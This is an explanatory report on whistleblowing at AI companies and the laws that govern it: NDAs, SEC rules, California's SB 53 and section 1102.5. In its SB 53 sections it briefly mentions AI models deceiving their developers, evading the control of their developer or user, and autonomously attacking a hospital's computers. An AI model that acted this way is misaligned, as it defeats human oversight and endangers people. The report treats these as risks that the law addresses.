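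Coxon's claims were narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He told CNN that current models could not cause human extinction, and he told Mills (2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared it would do so later.

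The closest he came to sharing inside information was describing how his colleagues talked. He told WIRED that people at Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He also wrote that executives privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but his colleagues could have contradicted him, and those who replied publicly mostly agreed.

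Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, although he still owned equity in OpenAI. He presumably still owed both companies confidentiality, but he could express his opinions without breaching it.

### Agreement from serving staff

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied to Coxon the same night. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. (Gold and colleagues' CNN report mistakenly gave the figure as under 10%.) He thought Anthropic was sincerely trying but still had no plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could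 kill all humans* (2026) quotes his colleague Samuel Marks as adding that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Marks said he was not speaking for the company. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own warning two days before Coxon resigned. He said racing towards AI that builds improved versions of itself was risky, and he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. He also argued that developers would need more powerful AI to make later systems safe, which gives a company a reason to keep developing it.

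These employees spoke publicly under their own names. The writer Cal Newport said in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the replies more shocking than the resignation. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to a follow-up post by Hubinger, an employee who had publicly agreed with the company's critic. In the post, Hubinger noted that Anthropic had acknowledged the danger in its risk report but rated it as low for present systems.

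### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he told members. One proposal before them was a "kill switch" for shutting down rogue systems. Coxon thought it might help in the short term, but that the world needed to slow the development of the most advanced models. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified by video.

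OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives to the council's hearing after Menin's office warned it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Meta also sent a representative. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it. Council members were considering bills that would let people harmed by AI sue its developers, require outside checks on some systems and give whistleblowers a share of penalties.

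### Attention, promises and law

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million, and about one million people had seen a February 2026 letter by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team warning that "the world is in peril". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects these figures and attributes much of the difference to timing, since most Americans had by then turned against new data centres. It also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. Attention is a poor measure of what a warning reveals, since Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's but offered less that a journalist could check than Leike's claim about computing power.

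Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a kill switch. But the Republican leaders of both chambers gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and a senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Many Democrats planned to take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority, and the party won both houses in November. Neither Congress nor the New York City Council seems to have enacted any of these proposals by early December 2026.

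Company promises are easier to obtain but don't always last. The Superalignment team began with a public promise, and OpenAI disbanded it within a year. The quickest reversal came in May 2024, when OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clauses a day after Vox published documents with executives' signatures. The documents seem to have worked better than general criticism, but OpenAI was also giving up fairly little. Coxon wants companies to develop their most valuable products more slowly, which would be a much bigger sacrifice.

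Insiders' public statements are most likely to have affected the law in California. A year after vetoing SB 1047, which Saunders and Kokotajlo had endorsed, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains similar protection for whistleblowers. The two had argued publicly for such protection and may have helped keep it under discussion, but many other people had argued for it too.

### Warnings without documents

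Critics have long complained that these warnings contain little evidence. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times on the day of the "Right to Warn" letter. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time.

Coxon faced the same objection. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wanted emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who feared that vague warnings would lead to "terrible policy". She also quoted Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, since he had revealed nothing non-public about either company's practices.

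Platformer suggested that the people who signed the 2024 letter may have said so little because their agreements forbade them to say more. That fits Leike's case too, since Kahn's sources knew the details about the chips but would give them only anonymously. It is a weaker defence of Coxon, who said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety and so does not seem to have been holding back a story of misconduct there. His main claim is about what competition will push companies to do with future models, which no leaked email could settle. Documents could still test parts of his account, such as whether executives who sound calm in public express more fear in private.

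Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is stronger evidence, because he leads the work he was describing. But his 10% figure is a personal estimate, and nobody else can check how he reached it. Forlini also saw one advantage in Coxon's vagueness, which is that other researchers may find it easier to speak up if nobody expects them to prove their case.

Some sceptics suspect that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful, or to invite regulation that favours the largest firms. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt", and his lost equity makes that motive implausible in his case. That motive is harder to rule out for executives preparing to sell shares to the public, though it would be odd to advertise the lack of a plan to investors.

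### Who speaks up

People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* listed twelve departures from OpenAI and Anthropic that came with public warnings, starting with the OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic in 2021. Almost none of the remaining staff could be worried, or half could be worried but stay for the pay or because they think they can do more good inside. Platformer noted in 2024 that most OpenAI employees seemed content, and that the vast majority had threatened to quit when the board removed Altman. But those employees stood to make millions from their equity if the company prospered, so their support for him is not neutral evidence.

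Surveys avoid some of this problem. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Concern therefore extends well beyond the people who resign, although researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

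The 2026 petition is a better guide to opinion inside the companies, because signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. But the signers asked for much less than Coxon did, and a signature does not show that someone thinks their employer is reckless. Amodei, who runs one of the two companies that Coxon accused, also signed it.

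## When do courts and regulators refuse to enforce these agreements?

US courts generally enforce NDAs and non-disparagement clauses against people who talk to the press. Companies have much less power to use them to block reports to the government, because several laws forbid it. The hardest cases are those where the company gave nothing new in return for the promise, or where the person criticized illegal conduct at work.

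### What a company has to prove

To win a claim for breach of contract, a company usually has to prove that the contract was valid, that it met its own obligations, and that the employee's breach harmed it. Under an NDA, it must also show that the information was confidential and fell within the agreement's definition, so disclosing a fact that was already public will not normally support a claim. Under a non-disparagement clause, the dispute is over whether the words were disparaging, and truth may be no defence.

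The harm from a disclosure is hard to measure in money. If a researcher tells a newspaper that her former employer skipped safety tests and a customer then cancels, to win damages the company has to show that the customer left because of her. Companies therefore often prefer remedies that avoid this problem, such as an injunction ordering the person to stop speaking. To get one, the company must usually show that money could not repair the damage later. American judges are reluctant to ban speech in advance, although they will sometimes hold people to a promise of silence.

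An agreement can also set a sum that an employee must pay for each breach. Courts tend to enforce the sum if it was a reasonable estimate of the likely harm, and to refuse if it was a punishment. The agreement can instead require a former employee who breaches it to repay her severance, which is simpler for the company because both sides already know the amount.

### Private arbitration

Many employment contracts require disputes to go to arbitration, in which a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a judge and jury. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court can overturn the decision only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or bias, and an ordinary legal mistake is generally not enough. Arbitrators' decisions also do not bind later cases. Because the hearings are usually closed, someone leaving an AI company might never learn that an arbitrator had already ruled its non-disparagement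 clause void.

Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company fired her in 2017. She published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in 2025. Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator that bars her from promoting the book or criticising the company. Her publisher can still promote it (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets*).

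In June 2026, Wynn-Williams asked a federal court to lift the order and cancel her severance agreement, which she said she had signed under duress. According to her lawsuit, Meta wants $50,000 for each breach. Meta responded that she had accepted a large payment, that an arbitrator had already found the book in breach, and that it was "riddled with false claims". *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'* (WTOP News, 2026) gives both accounts. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) puts the payment at $780,000 and reports Meta's argument that she had agreed to arbitrate by taking it.

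The judge ruled against Wynn-Williams on 4 September. He or she held that Wynn-Williams had given up her right to challenge the order in court by taking part in the arbitration for more than a year before suing (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The dispute over her silence therefore stays in arbitration.

Arbitration clauses do not bind government agencies, because the agencies never signed them. Employers must also leave staff free to go to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces labour law. According to the National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery*, the board upheld a supermarket chain's arbitration policy in August 2026 partly because the policy told employees clearly enough that they could still file charges with the board.

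### Something in return

A contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives the other something of value. A company therefore cannot normally obtain a new promise by offering an employee something she already owns. An NDA signed on joining easily meets this requirement, since the employee gets a job.

OpenAI's old exit agreement was more vulnerable, because it asked departing staff for lifelong silence in exchange for equity they had already earned. OpenAI could have argued that staff had accepted this condition in advance, since the documents governing their equity required a general release. But few people would expect a general release to include a promise never to criticise the company, so the strength of that argument would have depended largely on how those documents defined the term.

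OpenAI could also have argued that departing employees did get something new, such as a matching promise not to disparage them, or a place in share sales they had no prior right to join. Courts seldom ask whether a bargain was fair, so a small benefit can be enough. No court seems to have ruled on the question before OpenAI dropped the clauses.

Employees who accept severance pay usually can't argue that they got nothing in return for their promise. Both Neel Nanda and Wynn-Williams were paid for theirs, by Anthropic and Meta respectively. That may be why Wynn-Williams argued duress, which is harder to prove. She would typically have to show that an improper threat left her no reasonable alternative, and a court may ask why someone who signed under duress then kept the money for years.

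### Trade secrets reported in confidence

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or attorneys when reporting suspected lawbreaking. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, and protects them from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law. It also applies to secrets in court documents filed under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case if any document containing it is filed under seal.

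Any confidentiality agreement that an employer has made or updated since the law took effect must mention the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that omits this can still sue the employee for misusing a trade secret, but it cannot recover its legal fees or exemplary damages, which are extra damages meant to punish.

The immunity protects people from liability under trade-secret law, but its text does not mention claims for breach of contract, so a company could try to sue someone under her NDA for the same report. Judges often refuse to enforce a contract that would hide a crime from the authorities, but they may consider how much material the person took. A researcher who gave an official the three pages that proved her point would be in a better position than one who copied the whole server.

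### Reports to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a more direct rule. Rule 21F-17, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The main exception is for information about the legal representation of a client. Once an employee has contacted SEC staff, the rule also lets the staff talk to that employee without first asking the company's lawyers.

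The SEC applies the rule to private companies too, which matters for a company like OpenAI. Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company, agreed to pay $225,000 over separation agreements that made some departing employees give up any reward for reporting to the government (SEC (2023)). The SEC pays these rewards to people whose information leads to large penalties, and it treats a contract that removes the reward as an obstacle to reporting.

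A clause can break the rule even if the company never enforces it. Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, had about 148 departing employees sign agreements that expressly let them talk to the SEC but made them waive any reward for doing so. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) acknowledges that the commission knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had kept quiet because of it. Foot Locker had also started removing the waiver before the SEC contacted it. The SEC still found a violation, and the company agreed to pay $148,000.

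No court has tested this broad reading. Troutman Pepper Locke's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) points out that every company the SEC has accused under the rule has settled. A company with more at stake than Foot Locker might argue that an unused clause impedes nobody.

The rule also covers a narrow subject. An AI company could violate securities law by telling investors that it has finished its safety tests when it hasn't. But if the company honestly tells them that its model failed the tests, an employee who reports the danger to the SEC has no obvious violation to point to, even though the model may be just as dangerous.

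### The complaint against OpenAI

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply this rule to OpenAI. Their letter to Gary Gensler, then the commission's chair, spoke for "one or more anonymous and confidential" people and referred to a formal complaint they had recently filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The letter, which The Washington Post published, alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that the company required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to waive whistleblower rewards.

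OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process. Neither point settled whether the earlier agreements were lawful. Foot Locker, for example, paid a penalty over clauses it had stopped using nearly two years earlier.

Five senators wrote to Altman that month, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any provisions that could penalise employees for raising concerns. On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who has long campaigned against restrictive NDAs, asked whether OpenAI had changed its agreements, how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023, and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The answer to the last question could have helped test the allegation about consent, because a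 company that required permission might have records of requests. Grassley wanted answers by 15 August, but OpenAI's figures do not seem to have become public.

That October OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, which AIWI says explicitly recognises employees' right to report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI found no public record of the SEC acting on the complaint. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) identifies Foot Locker's settlement over such clauses as the first of its kind between January 2025 and May 2026, which rules out an announced settlement with OpenAI in that period. No outcome seems to have emerged by early December 2026. The SEC often investigates in private and can drop a case without announcing it, so the complaint may still be open or may have ended long ago.

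Even a successful case might have cost OpenAI little. Debevoise noticed that Foot Locker paid exactly $1,000 per agreement and suggested that this could become a benchmark. If 500 people had signed OpenAI's agreement, the penalty at that rate would be $500,000, less than a third of the lowest estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo's equity.

### Talking about conditions at work

The National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to discuss their pay and working conditions and to act together to improve them. Employees have this right whether or not they belong to a union, but supervisors generally do not have it, as Constangy's *No-disparagement, confidentiality provisions in separation agreements violate Section 7, NLRB says* explains. The Act may therefore protect a junior engineer but not the head of her team.

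In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), a hospital had offered furloughed staff severance agreements that barred them from disparaging it or revealing the terms. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers may not offer agreements under which employees broadly waive their rights under the National Labor Relations Act (*Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements Requiring Employees to*). An employer breaks the law by making the offer, even if the employee refuses to sign.

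This protection may not last. The NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, has filed a brief asking the board to overrule the decision, according to the National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*. Republicans have held three of the board's four occupied seats since August 2026, which gives them enough votes to overrule it. Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) notes that such precedents stay binding until the board replaces them, but that nobody can review the general counsel's decision not to prosecute. The agency could therefore decline an employee's case even if the law supports her.

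The Act also offers uncertain protection for warnings about AI. Staff who complain together that managers punish people for reporting failed tests are talking about their working conditions, but a researcher who tells the public that a model could help someone make a weapon is mostly talking about the product.

### Illegal conduct in California

California's Silenced No More Act of 2021 bars employers from using a non-disparagement clause, as a condition of employment or in a separation agreement, to stop someone disclosing harassment, discrimination or other workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful. An employer offering a separation agreement must also tell the employee that she may consult a lawyer and give her at least five business days to do so. The seven days that OpenAI gave some departing employees would normally have met this minimum.

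Employers can still protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace, and they can keep the size of a severance payment secret. It is less clear how much the law covers beyond the treatment of employees. A researcher could argue that its wording on other unlawful conduct covers lying to investors, but the company would answer that this is not an act "in the workplace".

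SB 53 prohibits blocking safety staff from reporting to the authorities, including through contracts, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains.

### The British approach

British law gives more protection to someone who goes to the press. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A worker can report a danger to health or safety without identifying a broken law, but she must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. A report to a newspaper can qualify if she reasonably believes it is substantially true, does not make it for personal gain and acts reasonably in the circumstances. She normally also needs a reason for going outside the company, such as having already told her employer. Separate rules cover exceptionally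 serious failures. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London whose managers had ignored a deadly danger might therefore be able to tell a journalist despite her NDA, but she would not know whether a tribunal agreed until afterwards. British law also requires employees to get independent advice before they can sign away most statutory employment claims, which may be why Anthropic paid for Nanda's lawyer.

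### One accusation, told three times

Suppose a former researcher at a private California developer is bound by an NDA and a non-disparagement clause. She knows that the company told investors it had completed its safety tests before releasing a model, when it had skipped a third of them. She tells the SEC, then a newspaper, then a podcast.

Both clauses, as worded, cover what she tells the SEC, because it is unpublished and makes the company look dishonest. But she is reporting a possible securities violation, so Rule 21F-17 bars the company from enforcing either clause against her. If she has to include technical details of the tests, the trade-secret immunity covers them as long as she discloses them in confidence and only to report the violation. She should leave out any advice from the company's lawyers.

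When she repeats the accusation to the newspaper, she loses both protections. The NDA applies to the fact about the tests, and the non-disparagement clause applies to the charge of dishonesty. Labour law probably does not help, since she is describing what investors heard, not how the company treated its staff. Her best argument is that the California law on unlawful conduct overrides the non-disparagement clause, but that depends on the broad reading of the law. If the newspaper withholds her name, her legal position is the same, but the company must identify her before it can make a claim.

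Whether a whistleblower goes first to the press or to the regulator can also matter. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's refusal to reward a man who had told a journalist about possible foreign bribery. He had given the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

By the time she records the podcast, anyone can read about the skipped tests. NDAs often don't cover public information, but many still cover facts that became public because the signer leaked them. If someone else had been the newspaper's source, the NDA would probably no longer stop her from discussing the story. The non-disparagement clause would still apply, because it does not depend on secrecy. If her agreement had a term like the one Wynn-Williams describes, she could owe $50,000 for talking to the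 newspaper and another $50,000 for the podcast.

### How a void clause keeps people quiet

A person usually finds out whether a clause is void only by breaking it and waiting for the company to respond. Suppose a former employee has $1.7 million in equity at risk and her lawyer is 90% sure the clause is unenforceable. Speaking would still cost her $170,000 on average, plus legal fees, and she may gain nothing personally. A cautious person could reasonably stay silent even at those odds. If the agreement is secret, she also cannot easily ask former colleagues whether the company has ever carried out its threat.

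The company risks much less by including the clause, because a court that finds one term unlawful will often strike it out and enforce the rest of the agreement. A company can therefore write an overly broad agreement and still keep whatever the law allows.

In an extreme example, Wynn-Williams alleges in her lawsuit that Meta objected to her sitting silently on a panel at a British literary festival because the other panelists were critics of the company. "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself," she wrote in a November 2026 essay that Wilkins quotes. She is under an actual order, so her experience is not typical of people who have only signed an agreement. People silenced by a clause that was never enforced are much harder to count. The SEC found none at Foot Locker, but employees who decide not to report something rarely tell the regulator.

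## Which reports by AI employees does the law protect?

California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to someone in authority at work. Since January 2026 it has also protected some staff of the most advanced AI developers when they report a catastrophic danger that involves no breach of the law. California law does not protect anyone who takes the same information to the press. New York, Illinois and the European Union have different rules, but California's matter most because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. No federal statute deals specifically with AI whistleblowers, although members of Congress have proposed one.

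### Reports of lawbreaking

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which applies to every industry, forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She must have reasonable cause to believe the law was violated, but she doesn't have to be right. The section was last amended in 2023, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, taken from the 2026 code.

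According to the text on FindLaw, the section applies even if reporting the problem is part of the employee's job. Otherwise a company could argue that a safety researcher who reported a failed test was only doing her work and so was not protected. An employer also may not punish someone because it thinks she might make a report, for example by dismissing her the day before she meets an investigator. The section also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity and those who reported a violation in an earlier job. The last protection could be useful to AI researchers, who often move between the same few companies.

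The section does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. If no law prohibits the company from releasing the model, she has no violation to report, and the company can fire her for writing to the attorney general about the danger.

### What SB 53 added

SB 53 partly closes this gap. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue.

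The Act's whistleblower chapter protects a "covered employee", defined as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a catastrophe that has happened, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. They also include someone stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), if this causes death, injury or loss of property. LawAI points out that anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for preventing that kind of theft, so the definition might cover a large share of a company's staff. Or it might cover only the few members of the safety team who work on catastrophes. No court seems to have decided which reading is right, so an employee has to guess whether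 she qualifies before she makes a report.

Besides breaches of the Act's transparency rules, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a risk must meet three conditions:

- It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
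- All of that harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, so investors' losses from a scandal would not count toward the billion-dollar threshold.

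A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. LawAI warns that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, although companies must report critical safety incidents to that office. An employee may still tell the office about a breach of the law, because section 1102.5 covers reports to any government agency.

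The Act bans policies and contracts that block these reports, and also contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report under section 1102.5. A developer must also tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and having them acknowledge it. The annual notice could help employees who are unsure whether they are covered, because the company has to decide whom to send it to.

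The new chapter also lacks section 1102.5's exception for trade secrets, which is a further advantage for covered employees.

### Reports on either side of the line

SB 53 does not protect contractors. Suppose a company hires a biologist on a four-month contract to test whether its model can help someone make a weapon. She finds that it can and writes to the attorney general. The company can end her contract, although SB 53 would protect a permanent employee who sent the same letter. LawAI considers this a serious gap because developers often hire contractors for this kind of testing. The biologist could argue in court that she was really an employee, and her case would be stronger if she had worked full-time for the company for years. Workers supplied by a staffing agency may be better protected if they report a breach of the law, because section 1102.5 treats some businesses that use such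 workers as their employers.

If a covered employee expects a model acting on its own to attack a hospital's computers and kill about 40 patients, the catastrophic-risk provision does not protect her report. The incident is of the right kind, but it would kill too few people. Nothing else in SB 53 protects her report either, unless the company has also broken a law. The Act's threshold depends on the size of the possible incident, not on the expected number of deaths. A 10% chance of an attack that kills 400 people also means 40 expected deaths, but it could qualify if a court considered a 10% chance "foreseeable and material". Ten separate attacks that killed 30 people each would not qualify, despite causing 300 deaths.

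If an employee warns her manager, writes to the attorney general, waits months without an answer and then goes to the press, the company still cannot lawfully punish her for the earlier reports. But it may dismiss her for talking to the press. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

A false statement by the company is much easier to report. Suppose a developer announces that outside experts tested its new model for biological risks before release. An accountant at the company discovers that it cancelled the experts' contract before they started work. She isn't a covered employee and has no idea how dangerous the model is. But SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements also covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the announcement may have broken state law. Any employee can report such a violation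 under section 1102.5. The company could defend itself by showing that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Even if that defense succeeded, the accountant would still be protected if she had reasonable cause for her suspicion.

The same reasoning applies if a developer fails to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or if a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework. What ordinary employees can report therefore depends partly on what their employer has promised. If a framework says that the company will not release a model until it passes a named test, every employee can report a release without that test. If it promises only "appropriate testing", employees have a much weaker basis for a report. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, though a vague framework may look bad to regulators and customers.

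### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must provide an internal process for covered employees to anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they were not told. The Act does not require them to act on the reports or tell the public about them.

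An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under SB 53. LawAI illustrates the difference with a covered employee who honestly reports a worry based on thin evidence. If the company finds out who she is and dismisses her, she may have no claim under the Act, even though she used the channel as intended.

Anonymity may not last long. If only a dozen people can use the channel and two of them saw the test results, the company can probably work out who wrote the report, and the Act does not explicitly forbid it from trying. The Act requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word. A company could apparently put its own lawyers in charge, even though their duty is to the company and not the employee.

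Staff outside the covered group may also have some protection when they use the channel. The people who receive these reports have the authority to investigate, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to such a person. But SB 53 does not require companies to open the channel to all staff.

### When the employer gives another reason

Employers rarely admit to dismissing someone for making a report. They usually cite poor performance, misconduct or a reorganisation, and sometimes they are right.

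In many American employment cases, the employer only has to state a legitimate reason for its decision, and the employee must then prove that the reason is a pretext. California makes retaliation easier for whistleblowers to prove. The employee must first show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, for legitimate and independent reasons. "Clear and convincing" is a much higher standard than "more likely than not", although lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. SB 53 repeats this rule for covered employees.

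Work Lawyers' *Labor Code § 1102.5, California's Whistleblower Retaliation Law* attributes the section's power partly to a 2022 California Supreme Court decision, *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*. The plaintiff, a paint salesman, alleged that his supervisor had told him to ruin slow-selling paint by tinting it the wrong colour, so that the company would not have to buy it back. He reported this to an ethics hotline, and the company later dismissed him, citing poor sales. A federal trial court ruled for the company because he could not prove that the sales figures were a pretext. The California Supreme Court held that whistleblowers do not have to prove this. An employee can therefore win even if the company's stated reason is true, unless the company would have dismissed her for that reason alone.

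Suppose an engineer writes to the attorney general that her company's safety report is false. Six weeks later the company dismisses her for copying confidential files to her own laptop, which she did. Under the ordinary test she would probably lose, because the reason is real. Under California's rule, if she produced an email in which her manager complained about the letter, the company would have to show that it would have dismissed her anyway. It would have a fairly convincing case if it had dismissed the last five people who copied files and had begun investigating her before she wrote. If it had only warned those five, it would probably lose.

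The shift in the burden of proof helps the engineer only in establishing why the company acted. She still has to show that her report had a protected subject and went to a protected recipient, and that the people who dismissed her knew or suspected she had made it. Knowledge or suspicion is hard to prove for anyone who used the anonymous channel successfully, because the company can plausibly say it did not know who made the report.

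### What a successful claim is worth

Under SB 53, a covered employee can ask a court for a temporary order against retaliation while her case continues. She has to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company can still discipline her for something unrelated. An early order could help an employee more than damages several years later, especially if she has equity about to vest. If she wins, the court can also make the company pay her legal fees.

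The fixed penalty for retaliation is small. Section 1102.5 allows up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, which goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million cover false statements, missing reports and breaches of a company's own framework, but not retaliation. It is unclear whether someone who reported only a catastrophic risk could receive the $10,000, because that penalty applies to violations of section 1102.5 and SB 53's whistleblower chapter doesn't set an amount of its own. The larger threat to a company is a lawsuit for lost pay, which at an AI developer might include valuable equity.

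LawAI also criticises SB 53 for not protecting family members, which matters in the Bay Area because couples often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 gives them some protection, since it bars employers from punishing an employee because a relative reported a breach of the law. An employer could apparently still punish the employee if the relative reported only a danger that breaks no law.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

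OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January 2026, just after she had been on leave. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February. OpenAI told her that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false".

Beiermeister had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT setting that would let verified adults have erotic conversations. OpenAI said that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised and that she had made valuable contributions, according to Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (2026). According to Sofokleous10's *OpenAI* (2026), she doubted that the company's safeguards against child-exploitation content were good enough, thought it would struggle to keep minors away from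 the erotic material, and worried that users would become emotionally attached to the chatbot. Members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being had also asked the company to reconsider. Sam Altman defended the plan as treating adult users like adults.

The public evidence fits both accounts. Altman announced the feature in October 2025, so Beiermeister lost her job within about three months of a controversial decision that she opposed. The timing is suspicious, but an executive who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague, and the colleague could sue a company that ignored his complaint. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to know when the colleague complained, what he alleged, who investigated it, what executives had written about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other managers who faced similar accusations. OpenAI holds nearly all of this evidence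 and has legitimate reasons not to publish it, including the colleague's privacy. If Beiermeister sued, she could demand to see much of it.

Even if she could prove that she lost her job because of her objections, SB 53 would probably not help her. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* called her a safety executive, and her team wrote and enforced the rules for using OpenAI's products, but that work doesn't necessarily make her responsible for handling critical safety incidents. The subject of her objections is a bigger obstacle, because erotic conversation involves no weapon, no crime by an unsupervised model and no loss of control. Emotional dependence could harm a million people and still not qualify, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

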